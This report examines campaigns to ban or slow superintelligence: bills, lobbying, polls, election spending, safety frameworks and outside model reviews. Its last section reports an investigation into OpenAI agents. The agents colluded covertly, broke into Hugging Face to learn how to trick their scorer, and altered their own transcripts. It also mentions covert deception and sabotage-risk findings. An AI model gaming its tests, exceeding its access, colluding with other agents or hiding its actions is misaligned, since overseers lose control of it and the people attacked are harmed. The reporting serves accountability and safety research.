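The American bill would also ban developing, deploying or possessing a system with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that this would make today's frontier models illegal. One of the characteristics is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors wrote in their press release that present models can automate research to build smarter AI and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, another of the listed characteristics.

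Another characteristic of the banned precursors, according to Roll Call, is the ability to deceive people. Apollo and OpenAI found covert deception in models from three leading companies in 2025, so the ban might cover most frontier models already on the market. The pause would let companies keep offering released models, but the ban on precursors might force companies to withdraw them.

The sponsors could answer that they do intend to stop some existing capabilities. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of people, and the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. This is a reasonable defence of restricting automated research, but it doesn't explain why possessing a model that can deceive people should be illegal. Developers don't yet know how to remove that ability reliably. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties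 cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which is more worrying if people can't tell which systems the law covers.

ControlAI's definition seems narrower, because no present system could overcome the armed forces. But "circumvent" is vague, and a prosecutor might argue that a model capable of serious cyberattacks already meets the definition if it can evade the police. MIRI's training limits avoid most of this uncertainty, because a developer can count operations before training starts, but they would also stop many models that pose no danger.

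### Rivals and inspectors

A country that bans superintelligence on its own may only give its rivals the lead, and Scher and colleagues largely agree. They estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The American bill would require the government to pursue international agreements and export controls, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause of this kind.

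MIRI replies that superintelligence would kill the winner of the race too. Whether this persuades a government depends on how likely it thinks that outcome is. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that building superintelligence would cause human extinction and a 90% chance that it would bring a decisive advantage. Because the advantage is nine times as likely as extinction, building looks worthwhile if the advantage is worth more than a ninth of everyone's survival. Most governments would presumably refuse to build on those terms. If the government put the risk at 1%, the threshold would fall to a ninety-ninth. And if it expected a rival to build superintelligence anyway, refusing to build would not remove the danger.

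Governments would therefore need reliable evidence that their rivals had stopped. Scher and colleagues name covert state projects as one of the main ways the agreement might fail. A country could also leave openly and start training on chips it already had, giving others little time to respond. If the coalition destroyed existing chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues reject this option because people would lose the safe uses of existing models. They hope close monitoring and the threat of enforcement would be enough.

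The draft may also be out of date. It was meant to halt progress before AI could automate AI research, and Scher and colleagues warned that it might become inadequate if governments delayed. A year later, METR estimated that AI had caused most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress. If a model that can automate research already exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which requires more intrusive inspections.

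Even the present version would give governments considerable power over companies and scientists. Under the ControlAI draft, inspectors could enter business premises without a warrant and operate a company's models. They could also keep its staff from watching the tests, which would make it harder for the company to train a model to pass them. A minister could order a company to stop an activity because it was likely to break the law. The draft sets out no special right of appeal, though the courts could presumably still review the decision.

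Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but they think the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. To limit government abuse, they propose defining the new powers narrowly, making their use transparent and having several countries share control. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close. If it is still decades away, or not possible with present methods, people would accept the surveillance for much less benefit.

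### What a ban would cost

MIRI concedes that its agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. The agreement would preserve some benefits by allowing existing models and narrow systems. Casar likewise said that he wanted medical breakthroughs, so his bill would not pause all AI. But a specialised medical model might be a poor substitute for a general one that could do research in many fields.

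An extreme example shows how much the length of a ban matters. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive and would otherwise prevent every later death, and that a ban would reduce that chance to zero. The ban would save 800 million lives on average, about as many as are lost in 13 years of ordinary deaths. If only people now alive count, a five-year ban would easily be worth it, but a thirty-year ban would not. Real AI would prevent far fewer deaths, and anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay.

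Scher and colleagues want to prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and governments could end a long halt early if researchers solved alignment sooner. This is sensible if governments would lift the restrictions. The American ban is permanent, so even if scientists later agreed that they could build superintelligence safely, Congress would have to repeal the ban before they could do so.

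### Banning superintelligence or slowing down

Some people who take the danger seriously prefer pacing, which means slowing AI progress without forbidding superintelligence. Several company leaders have called for it. ControlAI's draft treats measures like this as insufficient. Under the draft, a developer accused of intentionally working towards superintelligence could not use a voluntary safety code as a defence. A court judging recklessness would give no credit for precautions designed to manage the risks of superintelligence once it exists.

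ControlAI bases its position on the belief, which Sobel repeated in Parliament, that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under human control. If that is true, a company that develops it slowly will still lose control of it, but later. Letting companies set their own pace also leaves them to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Casar told reporters that relying on an industry's own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry".

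Supporters of pacing expect people to use the extra time well, perhaps by learning from more capable models how to make later ones safe, or by using the models for alignment research. Slower progress also brings benefits sooner than a halt would, and requires less of governments unconvinced by the argument for catastrophe. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had earlier called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, so a measured approach could still include binding rules.

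Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can safely do alignment research, because an early AGI might not be capable enough and a more capable one might already be too dangerous to trust. They also point out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a developer that planned to slow down first and stop later might stop too late.

Some employees of the leading companies share this worry. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the ban. Speaking for himself, he said he expects the present course to end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

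The case for pacing is stronger if dangerous capabilities appear gradually and models can help with safety research before they become hard to control. If either assumption fails, a ban is safer, provided governments can enforce it. A mandatory slowdown would also need many of the inspections that a ban requires. MIRI's plan begins with transparency and confidence-building between countries, which supporters of pacing could also accept.

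Reason reports that Casar later proposed a middle option in a podcast interview released on 11 November. He suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support. It would target the process most likely to accelerate AI progress suddenly, while leaving human researchers free to develop AI. The larger bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it, so Congress would still have to decide how much AI assistance those researchers could legally use.

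## Influence on legislators and the public

The British and American bills to ban superintelligence have far fewer supporters than they need, so the organisations behind them have to win over legislators and voters. ControlAI's British campaign is the easiest to follow because there are published figures for nearly every stage, although most come from ControlAI itself.

### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

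ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024, when it had no connections in Parliament. About three of its staff briefed the politicians who agreed to meet. They asked each one to sign a statement, support it publicly and later take action in Parliament. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) describes these steps. Its two authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

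The statement begins with the view of scientists and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. It then contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligence, which it calls a danger to national and global security. It asks Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but does not ask for a ban. Labour had promised this regulation in its 2024 manifesto, so its MPs could sign without departing from party policy.

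By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster (about 46 of the 650 MPs, and the rest in the Lords) and 32 sat in devolved legislatures. According to lgonza, nearly half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing. Politicians who agree to meet a campaign group are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore it, so ControlAI could not expect the same rate across Parliament.

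ControlAI also provides online tools for writing to legislators. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts more than 160,000 messages from over 30,000 people in Britain and the United States. These messages seem to have had much less effect than the meetings. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent over 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with 5 to 10 signatures, or roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

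| Date | Country | Lawmakers briefed | Supporters | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | US, UK, Canada and Germany | 279 | 110+ in the UK | ControlAI |
| March 2026 | Canada and Germany | 100+ | Not given | ControlAI |
| May 2026 | UK | 160+ meetings | 125 | ControlAI, through lgonza |
| May 2026 | Canada | 100 | Not given | ControlAI, through lgonza |
| May 2026 | US | 18 members of Congress, and staff at 90+ offices | Not given | ControlAI, through lgonza |
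| August 2026 | All four | 400+ | 125+ in the UK, 30+ in Canada | ControlAI |
| September 2026 | UK | Not given | 70+ MPs and peers for a ban | Signed letter, reported by the press |

The August figures come from ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*. On its American page, ControlAI counts "over 100" members of Congress and staff together. The May figures suggest that most of them were staff, but the combined count could give the impression that ControlAI has briefed a fifth of Congress.

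lgonza compared the campaign with eight others and placed it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. This is fair for a new and strange-sounding cause, but the comparison is a little generous. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won over 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI's 93 at Westminster come to about 70 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, recruited 87 MPs in about a year, while ControlAI managed about 46 in 16 months. The People's Pledge had well-connected leaders and a popular cause, though. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign got a binding climate law within three and a half years, which matters more than any number of signatures.

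ControlAI's supporters are mostly backbenchers and peers, and ministers hear far more from the industry. For the period from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza found records of 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies or their allies, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers would meet large companies in any case, but few heard ControlAI's argument in person.

### From a statement to a bill

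In March 2026, with ControlAI's help, the Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. It would have let ministers order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer and another supporter of ControlAI, later proposed a similar power in the Lords, as TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports. The government rejected the idea, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

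Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it and to seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). This letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures on the earlier statement. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, but the government said it was not the right approach.

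Parliament nevertheless began to pay more attention to the subject. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would open the first Commons chamber debate on the subject on 19 November. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could build itself without human control. He promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Burnham has therefore accepted much of what ControlAI says about the danger, but has not proposed the ban it wants.

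ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group has shared a draft bill with US congressional offices from both parties. TIME reported that ControlAI also consulted on the bill from Sanders and Casar. Opponents have used the group's involvement against that bill. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, repeats a claim that ControlAI drafted Sanders's bill in London, but the TIME report it cites supports only the claim that ControlAI gave advice.

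### Other ways to reach officials

Unlike a private briefing, testimony puts an organisation's claims on the public record and lets legislators challenge them. ControlAI says its work in Canada led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Miotti, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of FLI testified. These witnesses largely agree about the danger, so legislators would have needed other witnesses to hear opposing arguments.

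Demonstrations may work better on people who distrust forecasts. CivAI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, shows legislators how AI can produce deepfakes and fraudulent emails. It does not make public its demonstrations of more dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. The Arizona secretary of state's office has used its tools. CivAI supports regulation in general but takes no position on particular bills. A deepfake demonstration shows that current models can deceive people, but it is weak evidence that a future model could take control.

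Some organisations help people who understand AI find work in government. Politico reported in 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, with money from Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of fellows in congressional offices and federal departments. Congress has few technical experts, so the fellows fill a need. Critics objected that a private funder with strong views about AI risk was choosing who advised legislators. Horizon replied that it did not direct the fellows' work.

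Advertising reaches more people but gives each of them less information. The Alliance for Secure AI opened in 2025 with a six-figure advertising campaign that used different messages for conservative and progressive audiences. Its budget was far smaller than the industry's later spending on elections.

### Three open letters

In its March 2023 letter, FLI asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not stop. In a statement two months later, CAIS called reducing the risk of extinction a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", but did not ask for any specific action. In October 2025, FLI again asked for a specific measure, the prohibition of superintelligence.

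| | FLI, March 2023 | CAIS, May 2023 | FLI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | A pause of at least six months | None beyond making extinction risk a priority | A ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Signatures | More than 30,000 | 695+ scientists and notable figures | 136,000+ |
| Well-known names | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk | Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Mike Mullen |
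| Result | No leading developer paused | Politicians and campaigners still quote it | No government has adopted the ban |

The last two signature counts are approximate because they come from a *cheat sheet* for volunteers who meet legislators. Signature counts are also a poor measure of influence. The CAIS statement has the fewest signatures, but the heads of the leading companies signed it, which made it hard to dismiss the danger as an outsider's fantasy. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament that September. ControlAI based the first sentence of its own statement on the CAIS statement.

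Company heads could sign it because it committed them to nothing. Musk signed the pause letter and founded an AI company, xAI, in the same year. The 2025 statement showed politicians that a ban had supporters on both the right and the left, since its signatories included Bannon, who advised Trump, and Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills with similar aims less than a year later, but ControlAI and the sponsors were also working on those bills directly, so it is hard to say how much the statement contributed.

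### A book for the general public

MIRI had spent much of its history writing for people who already took AI seriously. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a large commercial publisher. It makes MIRI's case for an international halt, largely through parables. One part follows Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its developer and eventually kills everyone.

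The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the actor Stephen Fry endorsed it. Reviewers disagreed sharply, and several thought the book asserted its main claim more than it proved it. The title probably helped sales, but it commits the authors to a near-certainty that many people who worry about AI do not share.

It is difficult to tell whether the book changed many minds. Nobody seems to have published a survey comparing readers' views before and after reading it. A hardback can reach the bestseller list with several thousand sales in a week, so most people who encountered the argument probably did so through interviews and reviews.

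### What people say in polls

Americans supported rules for AI well before the incidents of summer 2026. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports a September 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if that meant "developing AI capabilities more slowly". The question combined safety with data security, so some respondents may have been thinking about privacy. It did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

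Surveys about superintelligence come mostly from campaigners. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults commissioned by FLI, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI under those conditions with people who never would. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned in Britain in January 2025, 60% supported a law against developing "smarter-than-human" AI. Most respondents had probably never heard a detailed case for or against such a law, so their support might be fairly weak.

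In the NBC exit poll for the November 2026 midterm elections, two-thirds of American voters said AI would harm society more than it would help. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports an exit-poll finding that 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thought AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the vote against the governing party. Both could be right, because a voter can have several major reasons. But Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* points out that many people who dislike data centres are worried about noise and electricity bills. Because the 56% figure combines AI with data centres, it probably overstates how much the risk of catastrophe mattered to voters.

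### Does extinction distract from present harms?

Some researchers who study AI's present harms say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the people AI already hurts. They add that this suits AI companies, since a speculative danger costs them less than a lawsuit over a biased hiring tool. This criticism became common after the two letters of 2023.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested how news headlines about AI affect people's worries about harm, in a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, then said how much various harms worried them.

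The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another.

The experiments do not show whether attention to extinction risk takes legislators' time or funders' money away from other AI harms. Reading a few headlines is different from hearing the same message for years, and survey participants can worry about many harms at once, whereas a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. Attention to extinction could also help to address other harms. SB 53, for example, began with campaigners who worried about catastrophe, but its rules on publishing safety plans and protecting whistleblowers could also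 expose some less dramatic failures.

### Opposition from companies and the White House

In 2025, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, a co-sponsor of the California safety bills, and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing its critics. Encode had filed a brief in support of Musk's case, so OpenAI had some grounds to ask. But Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the subpoena also demanded his private messages about SB 53. A small charity has to pay lawyers to answer such a demand even if it has done nothing wrong, and other groups may become more careful about criticising OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, publicly objected to the subpoenas.

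The White House has mostly opposed binding rules. The Standard reports that Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring developers to get a licence before they release new models, although it includes some national security measures. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, while FLI was asking every country to require licences and halt recursive self-improvement (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). He preferred to have company heads promise to "self-police". Vice-President J.D. Vance sounded more worried when he told companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", but he did not propose a law.

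### Money in the 2026 elections

The most expensive opposition came from super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing and wants a light federal framework in place of state laws. Meta set up its own committee, partly to oppose state regulation. Two former members of Congress founded Public First, which instead supports candidates who want stricter rules.

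| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave about half |
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

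The fundraising figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which reviewed federal election records for the Leading the Future network. The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Half of Public First's money came from a company that builds frontier models, so it should not be read as the budget of safety-only organisations. Without that company, the side asking for stricter rules would have had far less to spend.

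Leading the Future has the better success rate, but it gave a lot of its money to candidates who were already expected to win. Its clearest success came in June, when Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic congressional primary. The network spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. One advertisement against Bores claimed that groups funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried were backing him. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found this claim inaccurate.

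The victory also had drawbacks for the network. After employees at OpenAI protested, Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it. In November, the Republican senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, a safe state for her party, although industry committees had spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million supporting her, depending on the report. Candidates the network supported did not always agree with it either. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation.

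Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, won seats in the House with help from the pro-regulation group Public First. The group also supported several Republicans who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Neither network deserves much credit for the overall result. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* explains. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, almost four times as much as the two AI networks combined. Candidates who attacked technology companies did well in several states, but Democrats were winning almost everywhere that year.

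### What the new Congress might do

Sanders plans to reintroduce his ban in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. He also wants presidential candidates to take up the issue (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). The new Democratic majorities make a vote on the ban more likely, but senators can still filibuster it and Trump can still veto it.

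Wiblin thinks Congress could still pass narrower measures. Whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and kill switches might attract enough Republican votes to override a veto. Congress could also attach some rules to bills that a president is reluctant to reject, such as the annual defence bill. He considers a law to slow down AI development necessary but doubts that it has enough support.

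Hearings are the most certain gain, because the majority party controls the committees and can demand documents without the president's signature. Senator Ed Markey said that technology executives would "need to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Hearings could make public some of the evidence that outside researchers lack, but they do not require a company to act on a risk.

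### Campaigners, accidents and insiders

ControlAI had most of its British supporters before the summer's incidents. The statement had reached 125 signatures two months before OpenAI disclosed, in July 2026, its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. Sobel's emergency shutdown amendment came even earlier. His bill to ban superintelligence appeared in the same week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, so the resignation cannot be why ControlAI had a text ready.

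The incidents and the warnings probably explain much more of the attention that followed. ControlAI's published count of British supporters was still "over 125" in August, which suggests either that recruitment had slowed or that nobody had updated the page. More than 70 parliamentarians then backed the letter for a ban within days of the bill's introduction. Miotti himself called the public outcry after Coxon's resignation a "prime opportunity". Common Dreams also linked September's louder calls for regulation to the insiders' warnings, and reported wide industry support for an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

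Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support for action in Washington. This is one observer's judgement, but it is consistent with the small size of ControlAI's operation there, which lgonza put at about 1.2 full-time staff. Burnham's shift in November also had more immediate causes than lobbying. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports that it followed a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which the government was treating as AI-enabled. He had also heard from the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from the AI Security Institute, which warned that capabilities might outpace human control. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office at some point, so it may have had some influence, but there is no good evidence of how much.

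Wiblin expects that Congress will be able to override a veto only after another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack, and he wants people to draft good legislation before it happens. ControlAI's record in Britain gives this advice some support. The organisation could not make the government adopt a ban, but when the incidents drew legislators' attention, it had a bill for them to consider and an MP willing to introduce it.

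## Influence on the companies that build the systems

AI companies can change how they work without a law, and safety organisations have spent years trying to persuade them to do so. The organisations draft policies for companies to adopt, test models, and publish grades for each developer. People also move between the organisations and the companies, taking their ideas with them. In 2026 some outside evaluators began working inside the companies' offices.

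### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework ties a company's safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its models. The idea came mainly from ARC Evals, the team that became METR, which called it a responsible scaling policy and described its basic components in a post dated 26 September 2023. Under such a policy, a developer would state which capabilities it could handle safely with its present safeguards and test its models often enough to notice when they were close to that limit. If a model passed the limit before stronger safeguards were ready, the developer would stop training or deploying it until they were.

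People could accept the proposal even if they disagreed about when dangerous AI would arrive. Someone who thought it was decades away could promise a pause and expect never to need one. That October, Siméon Campos, who founded the risk-management group SaferAI, objected that the policies did not define how much risk was acceptable. Without a numerical limit, a company could always decide that its safeguards were good enough.

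Anthropic had published the first of these policies a week before METR's post. The company thanked ARC Evals for originating the framework that inspired it, so this outside influence is unusually well documented. OpenAI published its version in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks. METR's February 2025 list included policies from the three early adopters and from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42.

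The frameworks changed some of what companies did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security for its weights and stronger filters against questions about biological weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give dangerous help. But each company set its own limits and judged whether it had reached them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

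Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause went further, because the conditional pause was the part of METR's proposal that could hurt a company most. Anthropic kept testing its models and began publishing a roadmap of planned safety work and regular risk reports, in which it makes the case that the models are safe enough. The parts of the 2023 proposal that have lasted are therefore mostly testing and disclosure, which are useful but let a company carry on after a bad result.

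### The AI Safety Index

FLI tries to make weak policies embarrassing for AI companies by giving the companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index. It collects evidence about each company from the company's publications, outside tests, news reports and a questionnaire. A panel of experts then grades the company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The overall grade is the average of the six area grades. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators and added an eighth company.

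| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− |

No company got more than a D for existential safety in either edition. Four companies' overall grades rose between July and December, but FLI also changed the indicators and the panel a little, so the rise may not mean that the companies became safer. The grading is also not neutral, because FLI campaigns for laws that several of these companies oppose, and Stuart Russell of CHAI is one of the graders. But FLI publishes the evidence behind the grades, so a company can point out mistakes.

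There is some evidence that companies take the index seriously enough to answer it. In response to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) questionnaire for the July edition, OpenAI named METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs among its outside testers and said that testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. But METR had complained that it had relatively little time to test o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI's answer could be accurate and still give too good an impression of the testing. It also doesn't show that a grade has ever changed what a company does.

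### From release tests to risk reports

Testing gives outside organisations their own evidence about a company's models. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. ARC Evals tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself to other computers. It used an earlier version of the model and could not fine-tune it, although fine-tuning might have revealed abilities that ordinary prompts missed. METR later worried that people thought it officially oversaw the leading companies and would warn the public of any serious problem. It had no such role, and the companies decided what it could see.

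The companies also decided how long outside reviewers had, which has ranged from no time at all before a release to more than 20 working days. With more time, reviewers can design tests for the particular model and repeat them when something goes wrong, but the company may have to delay its launch.

Even a long test just before release can come too late. In January 2025 METR argued that a model can be dangerous while only its developer has it, because the developer may use it for research and someone may steal it. For example, OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so it would never have had a pre-release test.

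METR's work for Anthropic began to address this in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, when used by customers or inside the company, was "very low but not negligible". METR read the unredacted draft, saw evidence that Anthropic had not published and interviewed staff. It could therefore check the company's reasoning about a danger, whereas earlier testers had mostly measured a model's abilities.

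These reviews seem to have changed what Anthropic tells the public. After METR reviewed the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent METR a revised version on 3 March, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public text to match. METR (2026) describes much the same process in May for a report on the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic's August risk report received two more reviews, in October and November.

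The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can complement a company's own safety processes but not replace them. This is fair, because a company's staff know its systems far better than an outside reviewer can. But a reviewer who sees only what those staff provide may miss what they missed.

Companies also have some reason to be careful about whom they let in. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two outside partners. METR reported two security incidents of its own that month. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believed nothing sensitive had been reached, but an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target.

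### The Hugging Face investigation

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets, outsiders had their first chance to investigate a serious incident from inside a leading company. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

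OpenAI let in two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and talked to nine of its researchers. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, records of what individual agents did and thought, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied a much broader one. They ended up with a copy of a message board the agents had used and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw written reasoning. To check for gaps, they chose 100 messages from the board at random and looked in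 the transcripts for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that their set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test, and they wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. They recognised that the break-in was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Some also altered parts of their own transcripts. The alterations METR found were small trials, and the agents' stated reason was always to fool the scorer rather than people.

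This is stronger evidence of covert cooperation between AI systems than any laboratory test had produced, though everything the agents did seems to have been aimed at getting a better score.

The investigators could not check some of the most important questions. They had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which left out:

- the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards in training
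- their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how good OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs were

METR had argued in July that this kind of investigation should examine how the behaviour arose and whether it was part of a wider pattern, but neither question was within this investigation's scope. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, said the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the break-in at OpenAI probably mattered more. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in, supported publication and set an important precedent. *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, gives both views.

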